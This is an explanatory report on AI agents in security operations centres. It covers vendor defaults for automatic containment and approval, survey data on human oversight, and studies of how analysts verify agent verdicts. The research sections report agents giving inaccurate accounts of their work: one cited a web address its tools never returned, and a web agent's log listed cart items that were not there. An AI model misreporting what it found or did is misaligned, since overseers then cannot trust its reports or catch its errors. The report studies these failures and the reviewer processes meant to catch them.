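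The other feature, Autonomous Playbooks, is a set of scripted responses that the vendor writes and maintains. Palo Alto Networks' *Unveiling Autonomous Playbooks* (2026) says that sensitive or impactful actions will wait for an analyst. The company's *Autonomous playbooks* says the feature is on by default for customers whose systems date from 31 May 2026 or later. It covers alerts from laptops, networks, email and login systems.

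Customers can disable these playbooks but cannot edit them. The vendor adds and activates new ones automatically, so a customer that leaves the feature on in effect accepts playbooks that have not been written yet. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage autonomous playbooks* describes a page for each playbook that lists its important commands and flags the steps that need approval. A SOC manager can at least use this page to check each new playbook.

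Rules that a manager has disabled by hand become active again if the customer switches the whole feature off and later back on, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Enable autonomous playbooks*.

TechInformed's *Google’s SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reported that by June 2026 Google's triage agent was generally available and could support closing alerts and fixing problems. The agent itself produces a verdict, a confidence level, an explanation and a timeline of its investigation. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, it also suggests further investigative steps, which could later include advice on remediation.

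Containment is done by a playbook connected to the agent. Google Cloud suggests isolating a computer automatically when the agent's verdict is "malicious", but just flagging it for review when the verdict is "suspicious". In one of Google's examples, an analyst opens a critical case and finds that an isolation is "now pending approval or completed". Whether it is pending or completed depends on whether the playbook's author added an approval step.

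A playbook can also close alerts that the agent has judged benign. Some of those verdicts will rest on very little evidence, because the agent stops early if its first look suggests low risk. Google typically limits each customer to about five automatic investigations an hour, or 120 a day. In the earlier example of 1,014 alerts a day, the agent would automatically investigate about 12%, and analysts would have to triage the rest or start further investigations by hand.

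SentinelOne opened automatic investigations to all its customers in June. According to the company's *The Agentic SOC*, investigations run by themselves, but a response requires either a click or a policy the customer has set. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own* (2026) makes it sound as if the agent can contain threats without approval. In that account, the agent starts work when an alert passes a threshold, reaches a verdict and moves to stop the threat, while analysts watch and can step in.

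In August, SentinelOne announced a closer link between its agent and its automated workflows, which use the agent's findings to choose and carry out the next step. Customers decide where the software acts alone and where it stops for approval. The company does not say what the software does before customers make that choice. It reports more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, but not how many led to automatic containment or how many actions customers reversed.

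A customer can also extend the software's authority one case at a time. In SentinelOne's *Agentic Cyber Defense Defined*, the agent handles an incident and proposes a workflow that runs automatically when the next similar alert arrives. If an analyst accepts the workflow after suspending the accountant, that approval also covers later cases involving other employees, which the analyst hasn't seen.

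Blackpoint Cyber, which sells security monitoring through IT providers, released an agent in July 2026 that contains attacks on Microsoft and Google accounts without asking first. Blackpoint's *The Clock Is Ticking* lists suspicious logins and inbox rules among the patterns the agent looks for, so it is meant to handle cases like the accountant's. If the agent's confidence is high enough, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends active sessions and logs its reasoning. Otherwise, it passes the case and its reasoning to a Blackpoint analyst.

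This is the clearest move from approval to automatic containment among the products here. Blackpoint says it first ran the model beside its analysts until the recommendations consistently matched their judgment, but it publishes neither the threshold nor the rate of wrong suspensions. The launch article describes training data from millions of accounts and thousands of breaches, while the same-day press release from Blackpoint Cyber (2026) describes nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches.

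### The settings side by side

The table gives the documented position for each product. "Not stated" means the vendor does not answer the question in the document named. A dash means the column does not apply or there is no information.

| Product and date of document | Acts alone | Needs approval | Default | What the analyst sees | Undo | Review of benign closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
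| Microsoft alert triage agent, undated | Gives verdicts; closes false positives | Analysts handle containment | Runs on new alerts once set up | Verdict, main evidence, diagram of steps | Analyst can change the verdict | Optional; no required review described |
| Microsoft attack disruption, undated | Disables accounts; contains devices | Nothing | On, as Partyka noted in May 2024 | Notice and labels after the action | Yes | — |
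| CrowdStrike Charlotte AI, 2026 | Gives verdicts and advice | Whatever the customer selects | No automated response | Verdict, confidence, recommendation, explanation | Not stated for actions | Not stated |
| Google Cloud playbooks with triage agent, undated | Can isolate computers and close benign alerts | Steps the playbook's author selects | Not stated for containment | Agent's findings; proposed action | Not stated | Not stated |
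| Palo Alto Networks Cortex agents, undated | Non-sensitive actions | Sensitive actions, unless relabelled | Approval for ready-made actions that change real systems | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Palo Alto Networks Autonomous Playbooks, 5 May 2026 | Investigation and lesser actions | Sensitive or impactful actions | On for new customers from 31 May 2026 | Recommended action, highlighted | Not stated | Not stated |
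| SentinelOne Purple AI, August 2026 | Investigations; responses the customer allows | Steps the customer selects | Not stated for responses | Verdict and evidence | Customer can override actions | Not stated |
| Darktrace Antigena, undated | All its actions in Active Mode | Recommended actions in Human Confirmation Mode | — | Recommended action, in a phone app | — | — |
| Blackpoint Cyber identity agent, 8 July 2026 | Suspends accounts; resets passwords; ends sessions | Cases below the confidence threshold go to an analyst | Included in every service tier | Agent's full reasoning | Not stated | Not stated |

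The vendors document investigations much more thoroughly than approvals. Google, for example, describes each stage of the agent's timeline, but says only that analysts can review the proposed action before it runs. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure the Cortex Agentic Assistant* calls approval "a quick manual review and confirmation", though the company's *Agentic Assistant security* explains that a user can open the agent's plan and see its steps and the data it retrieved. An approver would also need to know who depends on the affected account or computer, but neither company describes a prompt that shows this.

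Another weak point for buyers is undoing an agent's actions. Microsoft documents that its product records what it changed and offers a way to reverse it, but most of the other vendors do not. CrowdStrike lets a customer return an agent to an earlier version, but that does not reconnect a computer the agent has isolated. An analyst could presumably reconnect it by hand, as with any isolation.

### Marketing phrases and defaults

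Some vendors advertise more human control than their products require. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* describes agents that complete whole workflows while keeping "the human in the loop for final decision-making and oversight". But Google's guide recommends a playbook that isolates a computer based on the agent's verdict. The guide lists isolation among the sensitive actions for which a playbook "can" include approval, so a customer who wants a person to make the final decision has to build that step.

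CrowdStrike prefers the phrase "bounded autonomy", which it defines as acting only within limits that the security team has set. It also claims that this "keeps analysts in the loop", which is true if the limits require analysts to approve each action. If the limits allow the agent to act alone, the team has approved its actions in advance, and the analysts are on the loop at best. CrowdStrike also promises that analysts retain control over final decisions, but in most cases the final decision is to close the alert, and the software can do that.

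CrowdStrike also exaggerates how independently Charlotte AI acts. In the headline on its product page, the company claims that Charlotte AI "reasons, decides, and acts at machine speed", but it explains further down the page that Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default.

Palo Alto Networks' *What's New in Cortex (May '26)* (2026) invites readers to imagine stopping known threats "without waiting for analysts" and describes playbooks that fix them automatically. In its launch notice two weeks earlier, the company had promised that the same playbooks would wait for analysts before taking any sensitive action.

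Palo Alto Networks makes stronger promises about its agents than its documented settings support. Its security documentation states that sensitive actions "never run automatically", and its *Architecting Autonomous SecOps* gives isolating a computer as an example of an action that pauses for approval. Both statements match the default, but neither mentions that an administrator can relabel isolation as non-sensitive. CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Unveils AgentiX Automation Platform* matches the documented settings more closely. It describes human approval as an option and quotes chief executive Nikesh Arora telling customers that "you can decide when you want the agent to act".

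SentinelOne openly leaves the choice to customers, inviting them to pick their "human-in-the-loop comfort zone". The phrase is vague, since a customer could be comfortable with no approvals.

Blackpoint's chief executive, Gagan Singh, says that human judgment "secures the outcome and always will". MSP Today's *The Next SOC Shift Is Here* says the same agent contains threats without waiting for a human to approve. Both statements can be true only if human judgment means the decisions that trained the model and set its limits, because no person sees a high-confidence case like the accountant's before the suspension.

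### When the approver works for the provider

When a company buys monitoring as a managed service, a promise of human approval usually refers to approval by the provider's staff. For example, in *Advancing AI Powered SecOps*, the accounting firm BDO advertises agents run by its own analysts who stay in control of response decisions.

Blackpoint sells to managed service providers, the IT firms that run systems for other businesses. If the accountant's employer is a client of such a firm, an uncertain case goes to a Blackpoint analyst, who may have no direct contact with the employer. Blackpoint says its analysts know the client's environment and can be reached by phone. They might have a list of approved VPN servers, but they would probably have to ask someone to learn that the accountant is travelling or has set up a forwarding rule for an assistant.

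The provider's analyst may still be a better approver than anyone at the client. A small business is unlikely to have a security specialist available at 3 a.m., and a proposal sent to its office manager could sit until morning. Blackpoint's analysts work around the clock and have seen many similar attacks. However, they are better placed to judge whether a login looks hostile than how a suspension will affect the client, so a sensible contract would give the client a say in which accounts the provider may suspend.

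Blackpoint's launch documents do not specify whether a client can require its own approval for suspensions, exempt particular accounts or set a higher confidence threshold. They also do not specify who restores a wrongly suspended account, or how quickly. The agent comes with every tier of the identity service at no extra charge, so a client may get automatic containment without seeking it.

SentinelOne expects its partners to sell the agent's work in tiers too. Chris Corde, its chief product officer, told MSSP Alert that a partner could offer basic triage and verdicts as one service and charge more for an analyst's response. A client on the basic tier would receive the verdict that the accountant's login was malicious, and would need to decide in advance who would suspend the account.

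## What security teams say they allow

A product's settings limit what customers can allow, and surveys are the main evidence of what they choose. Four security vendors published surveys in 2026, and their headline figures seem to conflict. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), only 14% of respondents let AI take some remediation actions on its own, where remediation is a loose term for stopping a threat and repairing the damage. Torq, which sells security automation, reported in its *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) that 72% of respondents were comfortable with autonomous AI for incidents of up to medium severity.

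*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey for Prophet Security, whose product investigates alerts. Of the teams that use AI, 57% have a person review every verdict before closing the alert, yet 43% let the AI take at least low-risk actions by itself. Cyware (2026), which sells threat intelligence software, polled people at the RSA security conference and found that 77% favoured analyst oversight over fully independent AI.

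Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the vendors asked and whom they asked.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What the vendor asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace, with AimPoint Group | 1,540 security staff in 14 countries, October to November 2025 | "Level of AI autonomy in your SOC today" | 14% acts independently, including some remediation; 70% acts with human approval; 13% only recommends; 2% no role; 1% not sure |
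| Kohgadai for Prophet Security, with ViB | About 100 AI users among 250 respondents, published August 2026 | How much the AI may do | 44% recommends and a person executes; 30% executes low-risk actions; 13% also medium-risk actions; 13% read-only triage |
| Same survey | Same | How the team checks verdicts (several answers allowed) | 57% a person reviews every verdict before closure; 40% senior analysts check a sample |
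| Torq, with Sapio Research | More than 450 security chiefs and SOC leaders in four countries, published 2026 | Comfort with autonomous AI, and where they use AI | 72% comfortable up to medium severity; 3% want approval for everything; 37% use AI for containment |
| Cyware | More than 100 conference attendees, March 2026 | Preference for "analyst oversight and control over fully independent action" | 77% prefer oversight; 32% have clearly defined rules |

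### Letting AI act alone

Darktrace asked respondents for a single level of autonomy for the whole SOC. A company that lets its software isolate laptops without approval but requires approval for servers fits both the 14% answer, that AI takes some remediation actions independently, and the 70% answer. Respondents who chose the 14% answer therefore reported that AI may take at least one action alone, but they may still require approval for most actions.

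Prophet Security's survey offered more detailed answer options, and 43% of its AI users automate something. That figure is not directly comparable with Darktrace's 14%, because only 40% of Prophet Security's respondents run AI in their SOC, and the questions about autonomy and checking seem to have gone only to them. The teams that automate something make up about 17% of all 250 respondents, which is close to Darktrace's figure. The comparison is rough because a group of 100 gives a margin of error of about ten points, and some of the companies still piloting AI may let it act too.

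The word "action" may also have meant different things to the two groups. A low-risk action could be adding a note to a ticket, which few people would call remediation. Prophet Security's list had no option for AI that acts once a person approves. A team whose analyst clicks "approve" to suspend the accountant's account would probably have said that the AI recommends and a person executes, and so would a team whose analyst suspends the account by hand in the login system. The analyst who does it by hand has more chance to notice something wrong.

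None of Prophet Security's respondents grants AI full unsupervised autonomy. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) surveyed 536 practitioners, and 7% of those using AI called their deployment fully autonomous. The answer option defined this as AI operating "with very little oversight", so it includes deployments that keep some oversight.

Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a commentary on the company's survey results, overstates them. It says 86% of respondents do not allow "even small remediation actions" without oversight. That figure includes everyone who did not choose the 14% answer, even the 2% whose AI has no role in decisions and the 1% who were unsure. No answer option mentioned small actions, and a respondent who chose "with human approval" as the best overall description might still let software quarantine a file on its own. Some respondents may also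 have more automation than they realise, since Microsoft's attack disruption suspends accounts without approval by default.

### Closing alerts

Of the four vendors, only Prophet Security reports how teams check verdicts before closing alerts. Its figure of 57% is surprisingly high, because several vendors built agents to close benign alerts without a person. Torq's *AI Security and Trust* gives the figure some support, because its respondents' most common complaint about AI triage was that it needs too much human review (34%).

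A team can require a person to review each verdict before closure without requiring a person to approve containment. Its analysts might review a suspension after it takes effect but before closure. This is how the same survey can find 57% reviewing every verdict and 43% automating some actions.

The other 43% of users do not require a person to read every verdict. Across all users, 32% test verdicts against labelled data or staged attacks, 19% rely on the vendor's accuracy figures, and 5% have no formal process. These answers overlap, so they do not show how many teams rely on the vendor's figures alone.

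Kohgadai also reports how often users say the AI's verdicts match what an experienced analyst would conclude:

| Verdicts that match | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | 30% |
| 70 to 89% | 44% |
| 50 to 69% | 22% |
| Not measured | 4% |

The median organisation in the survey receives about 100 alerts a day. If its AI handled all of them and an experienced analyst agreed with 70 to 89% of its verdicts, the analyst would dispute 11 to 30 a day. That is a good reason to keep a reviewer, provided the reviewer can find those verdicts.

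Because most alerts are benign, high agreement would not show that an agent catches attacks. A team would need to measure agreement on real attacks separately, and few seem to. Only 25% of the practitioners in Bromiley's survey track recall, and 17% formally track the false-positive rate. Many of the users who gave Prophet Security an agreement figure probably based it on impression rather than measurement.

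### Comfort and practice

The 72% in Torq's survey are leaders who feel comfortable with this kind of autonomy, but Torq (2026) says most of them have not deployed it. Only 37% use AI for containment at all, and that figure includes teams where a person approves every step.

Torq also classed the cases by incident severity, which is different from the harm an action can do. The accountant's strange login might be a medium-severity alert, but suspending the account on payday could leave the whole company unpaid. A leader who approved autonomy at medium severity may have been picturing an agent dismissing false alarms. Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Roadmap* (2026) addresses the difference, stating that a wrong detection mostly wastes an analyst's time, whereas a wrong response can take down a live service. It reports that 28% of leaders plan to extend AI into incident response within a year.

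Confidence also depends on whether people expect someone to check the AI's work. Torq found 97% of leaders confident in AI for triage and 92% for containment. Bromiley asked practitioners how far they trusted AI decisions "without human interaction", and only 37% were confident about triage and 37% about incident response. 30% were confident that AI could confirm a real threat, the verdict a suspension depends on. The surveys differ in respondents as well as wording, but a leader can easily believe that AI handles triage well while assuming that an analyst reads the results.

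Torq's 3% and Cyware's 77% are compatible because someone who wants to approve account suspensions but not log searches would not ask to approve everything, yet would still prefer analyst oversight to full independence. "Oversight" in Cyware's wording could also mean a period in which analysts can veto an action, or a weekly review of a sample of actions, so the 77% does not measure support for approving each action.

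Cyware's figure on rules is more informative. Only 32% have clearly defined rules, while 77% want oversight, so at least 45% want oversight but lack such rules. Vandenberg (2026) reports in *What Security Professionals at RSAC2026 Told Us About AI and Threat Intelligence* that another 56% are still developing them. Cyware's press release combines the two groups into the 88% that have rules or are implementing them, but a draft policy doesn't much help a night-shift analyst who has to decide whether the agent may suspend someone.

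Crowley (2026) found much the same among 444 practitioners in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*. AI was part of a defined SOC workflow for 36%, and another 43% used it outside one. Teams in the second group have no fixed point at which someone must approve the AI's work, although members may check it by habit.

### Executives and analysts

Darktrace published its results by role, and chief information security officers (CISOs) reported more autonomy than the analysts did.

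| AI in the SOC | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts independently, including some remediation | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Acts with human approval | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Only recommends | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |

Darktrace highlights the top row and suggests that leaders overestimate how advanced their technology is, while practitioners are more realistic. The gap is larger in the bottom row, where more than a quarter of analysts say the AI only makes recommendations, compared with one CISO in twenty. A CISO who bought a product with an approval button might say that it acts with approval, while the analysts rarely use the button and suspend accounts by hand instead.

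Analysts can also be wrong, because those who answer the survey may never hear about an automatic suspension that happens overnight. Darktrace does not say that it matched CISOs with analysts from the same companies, so part of the gap could come from differences between employers.

The overall figures reflect leaders' views more than those of frontline staff. Operators, analysts and incident responders made up 8% of Darktrace's sample, or about 120 people, compared with 29% for executives and 47% for directors, managers and team leads. Torq surveyed only leaders, so its figure of 8.6 hours a week for the time analysts spend overseeing AI output is their bosses' estimate.

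Other surveys show similar gaps. Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* reports a 2025 survey of 1,000 people for Exabeam, another security vendor, in which 29% of teams but only 10% of analysts trusted AI to act on its own. Bromiley asked leaders and practitioners an identically worded question, and 50% of leaders but 36% of practitioners said their organisation had a formal programme for AI risk. The survey included only 57 leaders, so the difference amounts to eight of them.

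Leaders and practitioners also disagree on questions unrelated to AI. Crowley found that 59% of leaders believed management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 32% of practitioners. He suggests that executives describe what they intend while practitioners describe what happens, which could also explain why their answers about approval differ.

Executives are sometimes the more worried group. Rapid7's *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026), based on a survey of 500 people by the research firm Omdia, found executives 1.6 times as likely as practitioners to be highly concerned about AI governance. But threat hunters and incident responders made up only 3% of the sample. Cyber Daily's *AI wins over security teams, but governance concerns rise among executives* (2026) describes the comparison group as operational security managers, and the concern as how AI vendors handle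 their data. An executive could have that concern and still be willing to let an agent suspend accounts.

### What the sponsors sell

All four vendors sell products that their results could help promote, but they don't all benefit from the same results. Darktrace sells software that can contain attacks without approval. A low figure for autonomy helps it argue that customers are holding back, and its commentary says that removing the human from the loop "can buy back valuable time". That gives it a reason to stretch the 86% figure to cover "even small" actions. On trust, Darktrace benefits from a high figure, because the finding that 89% of respondents have good visibility into their AI's reasoning makes such products look ready for more authority.

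Torq attributes the gap between what respondents are comfortable with and what they use to missing platform controls. It sells a platform with adjustable controls, so it benefits from that gap. Asking respondents what they are comfortable with would tend to produce a higher number than asking what they had switched on, and surveying only leaders probably raised it further.

Cyware had the opposite incentive, because at the same conference it introduced a product that it says keeps analysts in control. Its question contrasted oversight with "fully independent action", an extreme that few buyers would choose. That wording probably raised the 77% figure.

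Prophet Security has the most reason to overstate how often its AI agrees with experienced analysts, because its customers want to hear that AI verdicts are good. Its figures on human review serve its interests less clearly. They reassure cautious buyers, but they also show users doing work that the product is meant to save them. Kohgadai, who directs the company's product marketing, advises teams to give AI more autonomy as their measurements justify it.

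ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, has less to gain from any particular level of autonomy, although it sells AI courses and credentials. It polled more than 3,400 people about AI across their organisations, not only in security. Of these, 36% said humans approve most AI actions before execution, 26% said humans review selected actions afterwards, 11% said people step in only when alerted to a problem, and 20% did not know how humans oversee AI. These options separate approval from later review much more clearly than the word "oversight" does, so it would be useful to ask SOC staff a similar question.

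### Declared policy and actual review

The surveys are reasonable evidence of what security teams say their policy is. Vendors with different interests found few teams that say they let AI do everything alone, and 70% of Darktrace's respondents say a person approves the AI's actions. But Darktrace's figure doesn't measure how carefully that person reviews each action, so an analyst who spends twenty minutes in the mail logs before approving a suspension would give the same answer as one who approves it in three seconds.

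Torq's estimate of oversight time gives a rough idea of how long analysts can spend checking each AI verdict. Suppose a SOC has ten analysts, each spending 8.6 hours a week on AI output, and receives Prophet Security's median of 100 alerts a day. If the AI gives a verdict on all 700 alerts in a week, the analysts have about seven minutes for each. With 500 alerts a day, which 27% of Prophet Security's respondents meet or exceed, they would have about a minute and a half. The actual times would be shorter because the 8.6 hours covers other AI output too. Prophet Security's respondents put an average investigation at 75 minutes. Checking finished work should be faster than doing it, so seven minutes may be plenty for a familiar VPN login, but it is unlikely to be enough to retrace a difficult case.

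Respondents may not know the answer even to a concrete question. In ISACA's poll, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. To find out whether reviewers examine what they approve, a researcher would have to look at records of their work or give them some wrong proposals and count how many they catch. The records might show how long each proposal stayed open, which logs the reviewer consulted and how often the reviewer rejected proposals.

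## What a reviewer can and cannot check

Even with plenty of time and good intentions, a reviewer can check only what the agent's report allows. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, use "verifiability" to mean whether an analyst can confirm a piece of information without redoing the work. If the agent reports a rule that forwards the accountant's mail to an outside address, the analyst can open the mailbox settings and see it. But if the agent reports finding nothing else suspicious, the analyst would have to repeat the search to be sure.

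*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only as far as it helps them verify the answer. For example, software might judge whether a maze has a way through. If it answers yes and highlights a path, a person can trace the path much faster than they could solve the maze. If the path runs through a wall, the person knows that this path fails, but another may work. If the software answers no, there is no path to trace.

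Fok tabulates 29 experimental comparisons of people deciding with an AI's advice and explanation. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and those five were the only clear cases where the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Most of the other explanations showed which details had influenced the AI's answer. Fok classified the experiments after their results were known, which may make the pattern look neater than it is.

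A malicious verdict often rests on evidence the analyst can look at, such as a forwarding rule. A benign verdict sometimes does too, for example when a São Paulo IP address is on the company's VPN list. But a benign verdict often rests on the agent having found nothing, and the analyst then has to judge whether the agent looked in the right places.

Reviewers face four obstacles. The model may have invented a statement, the agent may not have retrieved the log that matters, the answer may depend on local knowledge the agent lacks, and a wrong verdict may come with a plausible explanation.

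### Fourteen months in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues give the most detailed account of how analysts deal with these obstacles on real alerts. Two PhD students worked as Tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC for about 14 months and built an agent based on how its analysts already worked. The agent looks up the reputation of an outside address, finds the internal machine that contacted it, identifies the machine's owner and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Its tools can only read data. An analyst decides what to file and closes the ticket.

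For the last four months, the researchers let other analysts use the agent if the SOC's managers considered them experienced enough. Six analysts, each with at least six months in the job, ran 108 tickets through it between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of them ran 100 of those tickets.

The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 98 tickets (91%), but they filed the same verdict in only 72 (67%) and kept the recommendation in 74 (69%). In 20 tickets, the analyst pasted in nearly the whole draft and changed only the recommendation. These analysts judged the evidence, the verdict and the recommendation separately.

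The published counts are enough to work out what happened to each kind of verdict:

| Agent's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | As uncertain | As malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts and made 34 of them less serious. They also deleted 34 recommended actions and added none. They accepted all 38 benign drafts. The agent may have been overcautious and right in every benign verdict, or some of those verdicts may have been wrong and the drafts gave analysts no reason to doubt them. The figures fit both explanations, and nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets to find out which is right.

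The agent probably saved time, though the evidence is imprecise. The recorded time began when the analyst loaded a ticket and ended when they closed it, so it included the agent's running time and any interruptions.

| Analyst | Median time with the agent | Analyst's earlier estimate of manual time |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a novel ticket |
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
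| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

Banstola and colleagues put the time saving at 30 to 50%, based partly on what the analysts told them afterwards. Analyst A5 reported saving ten minutes a ticket, but the recorded times support that only if most of A5's tickets were complex.

The study is also limited because analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked ones they expected it to handle well. It covers only one university, where most analysts are students, and a bank or a hospital would get different alerts. The researchers also built the agent themselves and changed it during the study.

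Banstola and colleagues take the analysts' edits as some reassurance against overtrust. The edits show that analysts read the drafts, and in 51 tickets analysts added their own screenshots, so they were often looking at the sources too. But the edits can't show what share of the agent's mistakes the analysts caught. Researchers can measure that share only if they know where the mistakes are, as in experiments that plant them.

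### Text the model may have invented

The agent's first version reported the results of its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one repeated every lookup by hand. They could not tell from the text alone whether a result was real or the model had made it up.

At the end of May, the researchers had the lookup software open each source page in a browser and attach a screenshot to the draft. The model handled only text, so it could not have produced the image. Analysts included at least some of these screenshots in 90% of their later reports. Before the change, analysts had used the agent on only three tickets in four weeks. In the last four weeks tracked, they used it for 48% of the SOC's tickets.

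The screenshots probably helped, and the researchers noticed a change in attitude straight away. But three earlier tickets are far too few for a comparison. Analysts also learned to write their own instructions for the agent, and the researchers improved the report's layout in July. The SOC expects screenshots in its reports, so some analysts may have valued them for completing the paperwork and attached them without reading them.

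The researchers found one ticket among the 108 in which the agent reported evidence that its tools had never returned. The agent named a web address as suspicious, and the address had exactly the form the alert described. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from.

People don't always question an agent's account of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates websites. When one participant was ordering food, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two items.

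### Knowledge the agent lacks

Fifteen of the university's alerts came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, and the agent marked all fifteen as uncertain. A tunnel lets people on the internet reach a program on a private computer through Cloudflare's servers. By default, Cloudflare gives the tunnel an address made of four common words joined by hyphens, followed by trycloudflare.com. The address is visible at the start of an encrypted connection, so a network monitor can match this pattern without reading the traffic.

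Attackers use these tunnels to control machines they have broken into, and the alert names one group that does. But students on a university network also commonly set up tunnels for their own projects. The agent had no tool for finding this out, but the analysts knew it from experience and closed all fifteen alerts as benign.

Banstola and colleagues say the agent lacked a base rate and had not reasoned badly. That seems right, but the base rate alone doesn't show what a particular tunnel is for. If an intruder opened one from a student's laptop, the alert would look the same, and an analyst relying on experience would close it. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst would need to find out whose laptop it was and ask the owner.

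In 26 tickets, including these fifteen, the analyst deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty and filed a benign verdict. Where the analyst knew something the agent didn't, the edit improved the report. But anyone who read the report later would not learn that the logs were inconclusive or that the verdict rested on the analyst's experience.

Instructions based on local knowledge can also be too broad. One analyst told the agent that nothing ending in the university's domain was malicious. An agent following that instruction would clear a university server that an intruder had taken over.

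A SOC can give its agent some of this knowledge. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, tells the agents in its own SOC the job titles of the people involved and whether they have just joined or are about to leave. It also shows them how analysts closed alerts from the same rule over the past 30 days. In the accountant's case, a travel calendar would help more than any of these, but the analyst can consult one only if the company keeps it and gives the SOC access.

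### A plausible explanation of a wrong verdict

The agent and the analyst disagreed outright on seven of the university's tickets, all of which the agent called malicious and the analyst closed as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of the seven a clear mistake by the agent.

In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their IP address. Some password-stealing programs use such sites, so a rule had raised an alert, which linked to a page about one of these programs as background. The agent assumed that this program was on the computer. It looked the program up, named it in the draft and explained how the traffic matched the program's behaviour. Yet in the same draft, the agent reported finding no matching activity on the computer itself.

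The mistake was connecting a real malware page to this computer. A genuine screenshot of the page would not have exposed that mistake, so the analyst had to ask what linked the page to the computer.

The other six were judgment calls. In four of them, an outside machine had sent traffic that matched a known attack pattern, and the firewall had already blocked it. The sender's address belonged to a large cloud company and had a clean reputation. The agent gave more weight to the attack pattern, and the analyst gave more weight to the firewall having blocked the traffic. Both had the same facts, and they disagreed partly about whether a failed attack can be called "benign".

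Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process was reasonable. In a second study, the researchers gave 12 people finished tasks and three kinds of summary. People found the most errors with a summary of what the task required and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process.

The researchers then built a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tried it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85). The groups were small and the tasks were unrelated to security. Even so, a SOC manager should not take an analyst's confidence in a clear report as a sign that the analyst has checked it.

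### Evidence the agent never retrieved

An analyst can question a claim in the agent's report, but has nothing to question about a log the agent never opened. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of agent displays, since people also need to see what the agent looked for but didn't find and which sources it ignored.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how much harm such gaps can cause. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. They took 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. An agent saw one alert at a time, chose its own searches, and either dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. The recording came with labels for the attack, so the researchers knew the right answers.

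Five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning were tested with the same model. The best, which made at most three tool calls before deciding, still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

Many of the wrong dismissals followed searches that returned nothing. The usual agent loop, one of the five methods, dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one of its searches returned a record and 98.6% when none did. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine.

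Across all five methods, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records. Of these alerts, 211 were attacks. The agents were right about the other 937, or 82%, because most alerts are benign. A manager who checked a few of these dismissals could easily conclude that the agent was doing well.

Empty searches account for 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals. In the other 391, the agent retrieved something and still reached the wrong verdict. The evidence was usually available, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five methods using the same tools. A human reviewer who ran a different search would often have had a good chance of finding it.

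Two of the methods had the agent review its own decisions, which made them less accurate overall. The review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong in one method, and corrected 25 but made 132 wrong in the other. A statement in the report that the agent has double-checked its verdict should therefore not reassure a reviewer.

### Making dismissal harder

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design a system called AIDA, which divides an investigation among three roles that a language model plays:

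1. The Strategist requests searches, then commits to a verdict and cites its evidence.
2. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and writes a challenge.
3. The Judge compares the two and either decides or asks for more evidence, up to a limit of three rounds.

Ordinary software runs the searches and keeps a permanent record of them. It distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run. The Judge may dismiss an alert only if the evidence points to a harmless cause or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing it.

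In one example, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist classified this as scripted access by an intruder, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary's rebuttal was that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the network, which fits a mail program reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA dismissed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14% for the earlier methods. It cost about 11 cents an alert.

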